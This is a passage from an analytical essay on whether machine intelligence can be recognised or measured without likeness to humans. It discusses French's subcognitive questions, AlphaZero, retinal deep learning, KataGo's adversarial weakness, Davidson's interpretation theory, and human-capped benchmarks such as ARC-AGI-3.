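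French agreed with Turing that anything that passed the test would be intelligent, but he thought such a test was of little use. The philosophers in his seagull example accept that a machine that fails their test for flight may still be able to fly. Their test also doesn't measure degrees of success, so an inventor whose machine stays up for ten seconds and one whose machine crosses an ocean both learn only that they haven't built a seagull. In *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet*, Neumann, Reichenberger and Ziegler (2009) called the habit of defining intelligence by resemblance to humans the most serious deficiency of the field of AI, though they admitted they had no simple remedy.

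The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use a similar comparison in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, but they apply it to what engineers should build. Inventors succeeded at artificial flight once they stopped copying birds and studied aerodynamics, and aeronautical engineers do not try to build machines that could fool pigeons.

The aeroplane comparison works because engineers can measure lift, range and load without mentioning birds. French's islanders had no such measures, so they judged flight by its likeness to birds' flight. Chess also has an independent measure, because a program wins or loses whatever its style. It is much less clear what the equivalent would be for intelligence in general.

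### Questions about a human life

French also argued that a judge could expose any machine that had not lived a human life. The judge would ask what French called subcognitive questions, which reveal the unconscious associations people build up through experience.

People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". French's judge measures this effect in a sample of people the day before the test, then gives the same task to both candidates. The one whose times are closer to the sample's average is probably the human.

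French also offered questions that look like ordinary ones, because someone might object that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence. How good would "Flugblogs" be, from 0 to 10, as the name of a breakfast cereal? How good are dry leaves as hiding places, or purses as weapons? The answers aren't in any dictionary, but people from the same culture tend to give similar ones. French thought that nobody could ban these questions without also banning questions about analogies and categories, which any good test of intelligence needs.

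As with the hard sums, small differences add up over many questions, so a machine could lose most long games because its ratings of things like purses differed slightly from people's.

French's other example was a being just like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Crawling, cycling and wearing long trousers would all be different for it, so its associations would differ too, and a judge could tell that it was not human. Nobody thinks that eye position determines whether a creature is intelligent. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he concluded that only a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy" of a human could pass.

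The main question is whether a machine can acquire human associations without living a human life. Turney (2001) argued in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that it can, by using statistics about which words occur together in text. His program searched 350 million web pages. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* (2001), reported that the program failed on even simple subcognitive questions, and that a clever judge could still catch a program that answered many such questions.

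Today's language models learn from much more text, and Jones and Bergen's judges often mistook them for people. That counts against French's forecast for ordinary judges in short tests. The judge French describes would be harder to fool, because that judge polls people beforehand and asks many questions chosen to expose differences. If a model trained only on text passed that test, it would show that human associations can be learned second-hand, and French's reason for thinking only humans could pass would be wrong.

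*Moving beyond the Turing Test* (French, 2012) argues for abandoning the test. French points out that people who press their palms together with the middle fingers folded down cannot separate their ring fingers. A machine without hands could know this only if someone had written it down, and thousands of similar facts have nothing to do with intelligence. He said he would be happy with a machine that admitted to being a computer, asked him to skip questions about having a body, and talked about romantic poetry instead.

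He also expected computers to develop an understanding that need not be "isomorphic to our own", meaning it need not have the same structure. They might notice patterns that people had missed despite their experience of the world. Chess and medicine offer examples.

### Chess ideas taught to grandmasters

In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, without losing one. LLRX's *1500 Years Versus 4 Hours* (2025) quotes the grandmaster Peter Heine Nielsen, who compared seeing AlphaZero's games to watching "a superior species" play chess. But strange play doesn't prove that a program has new ideas, because it may only be calculating further than people can.

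Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for knowledge that could be separated from computing power. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred in a position with lines it rejected, recording the network's internal activity at each step. They then searched for a concept vector, a list of numbers with as few large entries as possible. If v is the concept vector, z⁺ the activity on the preferred line and z⁻ the activity on a rejected line, they wanted v·z⁺ to be greater than v·z⁻ at every step. Such a vector represents something that the preferred plan increases. When a plan seemed designed to avoid something, they looked for a vector that satisfied the opposite inequality.

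Most of these vectors were useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and tested it on new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games explained each remaining vector better than its activity on grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of those left.

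In one of the resulting puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ended up on the same square, but the pawn's advance had weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the detour, the same sacrifice loses. Every strong player knows about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the way AlphaZero combined them was new.

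Four grandmasters attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. The largest individual gain was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

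This is modest evidence that the grandmasters learned the concepts, because there were only four of them and none studied unrelated AlphaZero positions for comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The puzzle score also measured similarity to AlphaZero's play, since a move counted as correct only if AlphaZero chose it. An equally good alternative would have received no credit.

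The result also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the teaching stage would have filtered out any concept too difficult for the weaker network along with the meaningless ones. The concepts that the grandmasters did learn became a little less alien, because "alien" describes a gap between a system and what people know at the time.

Some of the difference in style comes from different aims. Schut and colleagues point out in the preprint that AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to finish a won game quickly, whereas a tired human will often simplify the position to reduce the risk of a mistake. People also set traps that a perfect opponent would avoid but another person may well fall into. An unhuman move may therefore be best for AlphaZero but poor for a human with ten minutes left.

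### Sex differences in the retina

Doctors photograph the back of the eye, called the fundus, to look for disease. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict facts about the patients. The networks predicted sex with surprising accuracy.

The network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both test groups, one of 12,026 patients and the other of 999. This means that, given a random man and a random woman, the network would rate the man as more likely to be male 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

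Ophthalmologists had not known that the photographs contained information about a patient's sex. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested 26 ophthalmologists and found that they identified it no better than chance or than non-experts. They had little reason to learn the skill, because a patient's sex is normally in the notes.

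Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, built a network that identified patients' sex correctly 86.5% of the time. Doctors looking at these photographs can only guess, so a test that scored networks by their likeness to doctors would give its highest score to a network that guessed. A judge who knew the patients' sex could tell the 2021 network's answers from the doctors' guesses about 68% of the time after a single photograph, and more often after several.

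Researchers have since identified some of the clues. Poplin and colleagues found that their network relied mainly on the region around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes measurable differences, such as a more oval disc in women. It also reports that a simple formula using such measurements reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. People can therefore describe part of what the networks use, but perhaps not all of it. Delavari and colleagues trained their ophthalmologists to recognise features found with the help of a network, and the doctors' performance improved greatly.

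### Go programs with a blind spot

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human under ordinary conditions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. But it wasn't a better Go player, since human amateurs could easily beat it.

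Its most effective trick was to lead KataGo into building a ring of connected stones and then gradually surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. A person can learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

KataGo beats professionals, the attacking program beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacking program, so no single ranking of strength can put them all in the right order.

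The weakness has proved difficult to repair. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of such positions, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained to beat it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

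### Two ways to misjudge a strange system

A system may have an ability but still make errors a human would not, because something else interferes. *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, 2024) discusses the mistake of treating such errors in language models as proof that the ability is missing. For example, language models receive text in chunks rather than letter by letter, so a model may miscount the letters in a word. If it counts correctly when the letters are spaced out, it can count, and the problem was how it received the word.

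Millière and Rathkopf also describe a bias that can lead people to dismiss a machine's ability, even when it succeeds, because its method isn't the human one. The same reasoning would imply that Deep Blue couldn't really play chess.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argues that comparisons should be "species-fair". Like psychologists who study people, he separates what a system can do from what it does. Researchers can fool an image-recognition network with changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice. But the network receives the exact value of every pixel, while the human eye blurs tiny differences away, so the two are not really taking the same test. A fairer comparison would give both the same limits, for example by blurring the network's images or giving people only a brief glimpse.

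Human-like output doesn't always come from human-like ability. People's abilities tend to come together. Someone who can explain how a sonnet works can almost certainly count to fourteen, so we don't bother to check. A machine may have learned the explanation without learning to count. French's imaginary computer similarly says it can discuss the pain of hitting a hand with a hammer without having felt it.

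People can make both mistakes about KataGo. Someone who watches it beat professionals may assume it understands captures the way they do, because no human could play so well without noticing a surrounded ring of stones. Others who see it lose such a ring may conclude that it can't play Go.

KataGo has real skill, since it still beats strong players who don't know the ring trick, and luck can't explain that. But it lacks a reliable grasp of when a group is in danger, which any decent human player has. A more serious version of the second conclusion is that such a strange failure shows KataGo had only learned patterns that usually go with winning. This is right about the missing grasp, but it goes too far if it means that KataGo has no real skill.

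People also fail in ways that anyone can reproduce. Two equal lines look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards, even to someone who has just measured them. People can still judge length, but the illusion shows that their judgement depends on cues that can mislead them. The ring shows the same about KataGo's judgement of safety.

Sometimes an apparent skill is an accident of the test. A network that seems to recognise sex from eye photographs might have learned to recognise which clinic took each picture, if one clinic treats mostly women. It would then fail on photographs from elsewhere. This was a reasonable worry about Poplin and colleagues' result, and Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated it.

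Later tests support a weaker version of the claim. The accuracy of Korot and colleagues' model fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on images from another source, and was lower for eyes with disease near the centre of the retina. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.80 for a mixed group of clinic patients. These figures are well below 0.97 but well above chance. The doctors trained by Delavari and colleagues also succeeded, which is further evidence that the photographs contain real signs of sex.

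How widely a competence carries over to new conditions is therefore a better test of it than how human its failures look. How much a known failure matters depends on who chooses the conditions. Someone betting on KataGo can ignore the ring trick when the opponent is a professional who has never heard of it, but not when the opponent is Pelrine.

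## Whether intelligence can be recognised without likeness to humans

Chess programs can be judged by their wins, but intelligence in general has no such measure. Some philosophers have argued that people can recognise it only through some likeness to themselves. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, published in The New Atlantis, contains a blunt version of this view, in which a nonhuman thing's responses must make us picture it as a human being before we credit it with thinking.

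Three imaginary systems can be used to test the arguments. A board-game program wins every game, although no expert can explain its moves. A reservoir controller with no language operates a dam's gates so that the town below neither floods nor runs dry. An investment fund makes excellent profits by following the majority vote of three simple programs, none of which speaks for the fund.

### Intelligence as an emotional concept

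In a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, Turing gave one argument for the human yardstick. He called intelligence an "emotional concept" because, in his view, how far we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little plan, we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people may therefore disagree about the same machine because one of them has worked out its rules.

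Turing illustrated the point with a chess experiment, which was the first version of the imitation game. A poor player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person who works out each move by following written rules. Turing had tried a rougher form of the experiment, and he thought the player might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent it was.

Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, argues that Turing's emotional concepts are what philosophers now call response-dependent concepts. On a response-dependent theory of colour, for example, something is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. On Proudfoot's version for computers, a machine is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game that allows any subject. "Average" excludes experts on machines,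 and "in the actual world" excludes Blockhead, which nobody could build.

This reading explains why Turing hid the machine, gave it a human rival and measured the interrogator's response. Someone who cared only about behaviour could have given the machine a series of tasks.

Other scholars think that by "emotional" Turing meant "prejudiced". Proudfoot replies in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) that the game depends on the interrogator imagining intelligence in the machine, so Turing can't have regarded that response as merely a mistake. The response doesn't have to be a matter of taste either. An interrogator who tends to see minds everywhere will, over enough games, see them in the human witness as often as in the machine, so comparing the two cancels out much of that bias.

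Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, agrees that Turing held a response-dependent view, but thinks that intelligence is more like water than redness. On the usual response-dependent theory, to be red is just to look red to the right people in the right light. People also first identified water by how it looks, feels and tastes, but what makes something water is that it is H2O. A sample of H2O that didn't look or feel like water would still be water, and fool's gold isn't gold even though it looks like it. Wheeler argues that the interrogator's response likewise identifies a machine as intelligent only provisionally, and that the way the machine computes settles whether the response was right.

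Wheeler has two reasons for preferring this version. If intelligence were like redness, the theory would risk being circular, because it would explain intelligence by the interrogator's judgement, which itself uses intelligence. On that view, an AI expert who refused to call a machine intelligent would also be wrong merely for disagreeing with a novice.

The comparison with water allows for alien intelligence, since a machine could be intelligent without seeming so to anyone. But it may still require likeness to humans, in the machine's inner workings rather than its conversation. If humans are the standard examples of intelligence, a system that gets good results through a very different kind of computation might only resemble intelligence, as fool's gold resembles gold. Wheeler leaves open which kind of computation matters. There may be more than one, just as "jade" names two different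 minerals.

On either version, a judge can find something intelligent without mistaking it for a person. Proudfoot's formula brings in likeness to humans through the imitation game, where something appears intelligent if it fools the interrogator often enough. Peter Heine Nielsen knew that AlphaZero was a program when he compared its chess to that of a superior species. Sugawara and Tsugita apply response-dependence to language understanding without requiring imitation. In their account, a system understands language under stated conditions if its test results make an average observer confident enough that it does.

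Proudfoot also offers only a sufficient condition for intelligence, so even if she is right, a machine with a low win rate could still be intelligent.

A spectator who doesn't know the game may see no plan in the board-game program's moves, whereas a strong player will be impressed. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, would trust experts in a field to judge intelligence in that field. Unlike the experts Turing excluded, these judges know the game rather than how the program works.

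The reservoir controller is a harder case for the response-dependent view. An engineer who admires it may read its code, find a page of simple rules and stop calling it intelligent. Turing said in 1952 that people who can see cause and effect at work in a brain regard it as doing "donkey work". But the controller still opens the gates at the same moments and keeps the town dry after the engineer changes their mind.

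### Davidson on interpretation

The philosopher Donald Davidson began by asking how we find out what anyone thinks. He argues in *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values* that a belief is about something only because of its links with other beliefs. Someone can be wrong about a disease, but if they had no true beliefs about what disease is, we would have no reason to suppose they were thinking about disease.

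An interpreter therefore has to start by assuming a good deal of agreement. If a dog walks past and the other person reacts, the interpreter's best guess is that the person shares the interpreter's belief that a dog is there. The interpreter must also assume that the person is broadly consistent. If the person seems to flatly contradict themselves, the interpreter has most likely misunderstood.

Davidson extends this to desires, because we have to work out what people want and what they believe at the same time. He concludes that if we interpret someone correctly, we share many important beliefs and values with them. He means this as a condition of interpreting anyone at all, not as a discovery about human nature or advice to be generous. He had gone further in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), where he argued that any evidence that we could never interpret a creature's utterances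 would also be evidence that they were not speech.

One objection is that this only describes our limitations, and that a creature could have thoughts we can't interpret. Davidson answers that we have no concept of what beliefs "really" are beyond the one we use in interpreting people. If he is right, nobody could have good reason to credit a machine with thoughts while finding all of them unintelligible.

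Of the three arguments, Davidson's gives the strongest support for using humans as the yardstick, but the likeness it requires is very different from the likeness that wins imitation games. Davidson writes that if his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would change his mind about what people can be made of, not about whether his friend was a person. The agreement his argument requires is about what is true. In the earlier example of hard sums, the human witness got 60% right. An interpreter who can do the sums will agree more often with a machine that gets them all right than with the human, so the machine's answers are easier to interpret, even though it scores lower on likeness to humans.

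However, interpreters still judge by their own view of the truth, so superior knowledge can look like error. The board-game program avoids this problem because it agrees with its opponents about so much. It obeys the rules and captures pieces when that is plainly useful, so a baffling move looks like a deep idea or a rare blunder. A system that knew better than us about nearly everything would be harder to interpret, because we would have little agreement to start from.

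In his essay on Turing's test, Davidson jokes that any object can take the test, even a pebble that never replies, and that a judge might mistake the pebble for "an especially truculent woman". The reservoir controller would do exactly as well as the pebble. Davidson also held that a creature without language has no thoughts, so on his view the controller has none.

Davidson thought that Turing's teleprinter hid too much from the judge, even if the machine talked at length. He argued that to know what a speaker means, we have to see what in our shared surroundings causes the speaker's words. Kuczynski replies in *Davidson on Turing* that some concepts involve a causal connection with their objects, but it doesn't follow that anything rational must have such connections. Arithmetic is a plausible example, since we have no causal contact with numbers.

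The fund fails Davidson's requirement of consistency. Suppose its three programs vote on whether interest rates will fall, whether oil prices will rise, and whether both will happen. The first votes yes on all three, the second only on interest rates, and the third only on oil prices. The fund then predicts, by two votes to one in each case, that rates will fall, that oil will rise, and that they won't both happen. Each program's votes are consistent, but the fund's predictions contradict each other. Davidson would have good reason to doubt that the fund has beliefs, though it might still make more money than any human investor.

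### One agreed example

The practical argument for using humans as the yardstick is that nobody can check a test of general intelligence without a clear case of it, and people are the only case everyone agrees on. People also show that general intelligence is possible. Proudfoot quotes Turing's remark that if we did not know that brains can do these things in a reasonable time, we might think it hopeless to try with a machine.

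This is a good reason to try any proposed test on people, and to distrust one that most people fail and pebbles pass, but it is not a reason to put the top of the scale at the human level. A shopkeeper can check a set of scales with a one-kilogram weight and then use them for a five-kilogram sack, though the check doesn't prove they are accurate at five kilograms. *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* suggests a series of progressively harder tests in which the human player changes from a child to an adult. This would provide more points for comparison, but the series would end with the ablest adult.

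A single example of intelligence also can't show which of its features matter. People have language and speak for themselves, while the reservoir controller has no language and the fund has no speaker. Studying people alone won't tell us whether intelligence requires language or a speaker.

Pantsar thinks that Turing mainly wanted to prevent false negatives, in which people fail to recognise an intelligent machine. Some of Turing's contemporaries doubted that anything but a living brain could think, and a machine that talked like a person would have been good evidence against that view. But the same test can cause false negatives for systems that are unlike people.

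### Thought and effectiveness

The main reply to all these arguments is that recognising thought differs from recognising the ability to get results. We can find out how well the reservoir controller controls the water without deciding whether it thinks. To do this, an observer must be able to name the goal, check the outcome, and have some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose the town flooded in about three years out of ten when engineers worked the gates, and hasn't flooded in the 20 years since the controller took over. If the yearly chance of flooding had stayed the same, the chance of 20 years without a flood would be about 1 in 1,250. Mild winters might explain part of the difference, and an observer could check this in the rainfall records. The observer needs no opinion about the controller's beliefs, and the controller doesn't have to resemble the engineers to get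 credit for doing better than they did.

A defender of the human standard can answer that the observer has still attributed a goal, because success can't be measured without one. An observer who chooses the goal after seeing the results can make anything look effective. A stone at the bottom of a pond would be perfectly effective if its goal were to stay there, as would a player who loses every game if the goal were to lose.

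An observer can avoid attributing a goal to a system by setting one in advance, as the rules of chess do. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter do this in their formal measure of intelligence, which builds a reward into every task. But a low score may then mean either that the system can't reach the goal or that it is pursuing a different one, as a grandmother does when she lets her grandson win. Turing's test has the same weakness and also penalises superhuman skill, which a measure of results doesn't.

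Outside a test, there may be no set goal, so the observer has to infer one from behaviour. Davidson's problem then returns, because the observer can't infer what a system wants without assuming something about what it believes. A warehouse robot that keeps stacking boxes in front of a door may be trying to block the exit, or it may be trying to stack them against a wall and have mistaken the door for part of one.

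The observer can tell these explanations apart by experiment. If the robot also blocks a second exit when someone opens one, and finds another route when someone bars its way, the explanation that it is trying to block the exits helps predict its behaviour. Wheeler quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's similar idea that a true believer is simply a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and suggests that this too makes belief depend on human responses. But a prediction can turn out to be false, so it is a better check than an impression of intelligence.

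Using prediction to recognise intelligence seems to conflict with Turing's remark that we see less intelligence in things we can predict, though both can be right. The board-game program's opponents can't predict its next move, but they can safely predict that it will win.

The observer needed some common ground with the robot to infer its goal. The observer had to assume that the robot could detect doors and boxes, and that it wanted roughly the same thing from one hour to the next. They didn't need to share the robot's values, since the observer may have no wish to block exits. Davidson himself allows that, within limits, desires may be able to differ from ours more than beliefs can.

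Davidson's argument therefore remains strong about what a system believes or means, and it still has some force when we have to work out what a system wants. It also shows that measures of results can miss some successes. If a system pursued something we had no concept of, or affected things that nobody monitors, we would probably mistake its successes for noise. But where people can name an outcome and check it, as they can with floods and profits, they can measure how well a system brings it about, even if the system barely resembles them and far exceeds the best human performance.

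## Tests that stop at the human score without asking for likeness

Many tests of AI measure results but still stop at the human level. They use human performance as the mark to reach, and a machine that exceeds it gets the same score as one that only matches it.

### Four situations beyond human performance

Hernández-Orallo sorts AI tests by what happens once a machine overtakes people. He calls the four possible situations ceiling, projectional, transitional and universal.

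In a ceiling situation, there is nothing to measure beyond the human level, either because people decide what counts as correct or because the task is to seem human. The Turing test is a clear example. Image recognition also fits when people supply the labels. Suppose 2% of the pictures show coyotes, and the labellers called every coyote a wolf. A network that labels the coyotes correctly will score at most 98%, while one that copies the mistake can score 100%. So at the very top, this accuracy test rewards likeness to the labellers.

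In a projectional situation, the score keeps rising but nobody knows how to interpret the extra points. In Pac-Man, for example, a machine scored almost four times as much as the best human player. If the game's designers had made each ghost worth ten times as many points, that ratio could have been quite different, even if both had played the same way.

A transitional test uses the human score as its first target and gets harder once machines reach it. For instance, researchers can add noise or blur to the test's images so that machines have room to improve again. They can also create new images themselves, so they know what each one shows without anyone labeling it.

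A universal test does not depend on human performance. Hernández-Orallo's example is the diagnosis of brain cancer, where the correct answer is whether the patient develops the disease within a set time, such as five years. Suppose 40 out of 1,000 patients do, and a doctor and a machine each pick out 60 patients as likely cases. If the doctor's 60 include 24 of the 40 and the machine's include 36, the machine is the better predictor, even if the doctor disagreed with most of its choices. The networks that recognised a patient's sex from a photograph of the eye could be scored in the same way, against the patients' records.

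Researchers often replace a test with a harder one when machines reach the human level. The image collection CIFAR10 has a harder companion, CIFAR100, and SuperGLUE succeeded the language test GLUE. Hernández-Orallo thinks this cycle comes from using human intelligence as the standard. The cycle also interrupts the record of progress, since a score of 70% on the new test can't be compared directly with 95% on the old one.

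People can set some questions that they can't answer themselves because, as Hernández-Orallo points out, setting a question, answering it and checking the answer take different amounts of effort. For example, they can ask a machine to recover two enormous primes from their product. They can also easily check whether a robot has got out of a maze. But judging the translation of a poem is hard, and confirming that a route is the shortest means comparing it with many others. Tests with answers this hard to check usually rely on human judges, whose own limits then limit the test.

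### Definitions of general AI that end at the human mark

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on ten broad abilities taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, mathematics, memory and speed. Each ability counts for 10% of the total. The paper gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%.

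GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so a later model that proved theorems no mathematician could prove would also get 10. GPT-5 also received full marks for reading speed, and it would have received the same marks if it read a thousand times faster. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are "far smarter on some specific tasks" than well-educated people, and say they are not trying to measure the combined skills of all such people.

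Because the ten abilities add up to one total, the cap also affects comparisons between systems. A machine that only just matches the adult in every ability scores 100%, while one that vastly exceeds the adult in nine but can't store new memories scores 90%. This ranks the machines correctly by whether they have an adult's versatility, but not by their skill at chemistry. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and 0% for storing memories would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the ten scores as well as the total.

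The 100% mark represents someone who has mastered every tested ability, which many people with a university degree have not. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, praises this one for stating its human reference precisely, but notes that the definition doesn't settle whether performing well when prompted is enough.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme in 2023 that includes a superhuman tier. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* lists its six levels as no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that the scheme treats depth (how well a system does a task) separately from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). So a chess engine can be superhuman in depth but still narrow.

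This improves on a score that ends at the educated adult, but the levels use percentiles of human performance, which stop at the best human. A program slightly better than the world chess champion and one that could beat that program in every game would both be superhuman, so the top tier doesn't measure how far a machine has exceeded human performance.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that today's language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson of their university, they look for evidence at three levels. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires achievements such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.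 They think the leading models have reached the first two levels and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

They leave out the third level because very few people would reach it, and nobody concludes that everyone else lacks general intelligence. This is a good argument about where to put the threshold. It also means that their "superhuman" level includes the few scientists who have made such discoveries. A machine at that level would surpass the ordinary expert, but perhaps not the best individual or a large research institute.

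Critics have found a different human limit in the argument. Chen and colleagues start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then reject the objection that intelligence needs a body as biased towards humans. Daniel Story, commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy site Daily Nous, found this puzzling because the definition is itself built around humans. He wrote that a bodiless alien might be intelligent but would not meet a definition based on what people can do.

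Chen and colleagues could drop the list and keep their conclusion, but they would then need another account of what makes intelligence general. As long as the list stays, an ability that no human has cannot count towards generality. Johnson reports that they mention the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently, to show that general intelligence doesn't require every ability. This means people don't fail the test for lacking that ability, but it still doesn't count towards the octopus's generality.

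Tim Maudlin, also commenting on the Daily Nous post, raised the same look-up table objection as Block. He added that knowing an answer came from a human brain is legitimate evidence, so the same answer from a machine does not justify the same conclusion. Both points concern whether to call the models intelligent, not how well they solve olympiad problems.

### Playing better than the human baseline

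ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games on a grid, with no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the games, published its scoring rules in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because the player can learn from each action.

For each level, the foundation divides the human number of actions by the machine's and squares the result. If people need 10 actions, a machine that needs 20 gets 25% of the credit, and one that needs 100 would get 1%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that squaring heavily penalizes unguided exploration. The official leaderboard also stops a machine at five times the human number of actions, so a machine that finishes a level there earns at least 4% of the credit.

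The human baseline has varied. The March 2026 rules use the second-best of ten players, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, uses the median among the players who finished the level. Suppose the second-best player took 12 actions, the median player 20 and the machine 15. The machine gets 64% when compared with the second-best player and full credit when compared with the median player.

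The median also leaves out everyone who gave up. Foundation staff kept a game only if at least two of its ten testers completed it, which is what they mean by saying that humans can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists ten players for the game sp80, of whom two completed all six levels and three completed only one. Matching the baseline on such a game means matching people who are better at it than most.

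A player more efficient than the baseline gets little or no extra credit. The March rules cap every level at 100%. An April revision lets a single level earn up to 115% but still caps the whole game at 100%, so a fast level can make up for a slightly slow one in the same game, but not for a failure in another game.

The foundation sensibly caps the credit for each level so that one exploit can't inflate the score for a whole game. In its example, a level takes people 20 actions, and an AI finishes it in two by exploiting a fault in the game. Without a cap, the squared ratio would give the AI 100 times the normal credit for that level. If this were the first of five levels, which counts for a fifteenth of the game, the AI would score 667% for the game even if it failed the other four.

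When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and determines what it can carry over from one move to the next. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods of preserving the model's earlier reasoning. Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

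ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings, which differ in how much the model reasons before it acts. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's methods. The standard version can still distinguish between models, and between settings of one model, but scores with OpenAI's methods have almost no room left to rise.

Near the top, the score also depends mostly on where a model plays badly. With OpenAI's methods and its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its score for that run was 98.6%. Without the cap, a level finished with 51.7% fewer actions than the baseline would earn more than four times full credit. The capped score reflects almost none of this advantage. Judging how good Astra is at these games requires the action counts, which ARC Prize published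 alongside the score.

Human performance does not cap those counts, although each level still has a smallest possible number of moves. The counts also measure only one kind of efficiency. Astra learned from less experience than people did, but its 98.6% run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games in the set, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

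ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small and follow fixed rules, unlike the open-ended problems of the real world. But the result does refute one of ARC Prize's predictions from before the launch, that machines would still need more actions than people even when they could finish the games.

### Why a cap does less harm than a peak

If ARC-AGI-3 rewarded likeness to humans, Astra would have lost marks for finishing levels in half the usual number of moves, and it could have raised its score by making unnecessary moves. When scores are simply capped at the human level, a machine gains nothing by hiding its skill. On any one ability, a better system scores at least as high as a worse one, barring luck or a fault in the test, so a full score is evidence that the machine has at least reached the human level.

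Such a test stops measuring improvement once a model matches the human score. Suppose one model needs 90% as many actions as a human, its successor needs 50% and the next needs 20%. All three get full marks, so a chart of their scores would look as if progress had stopped just when the models were getting further ahead of people.

### Whether progress is a single ladder

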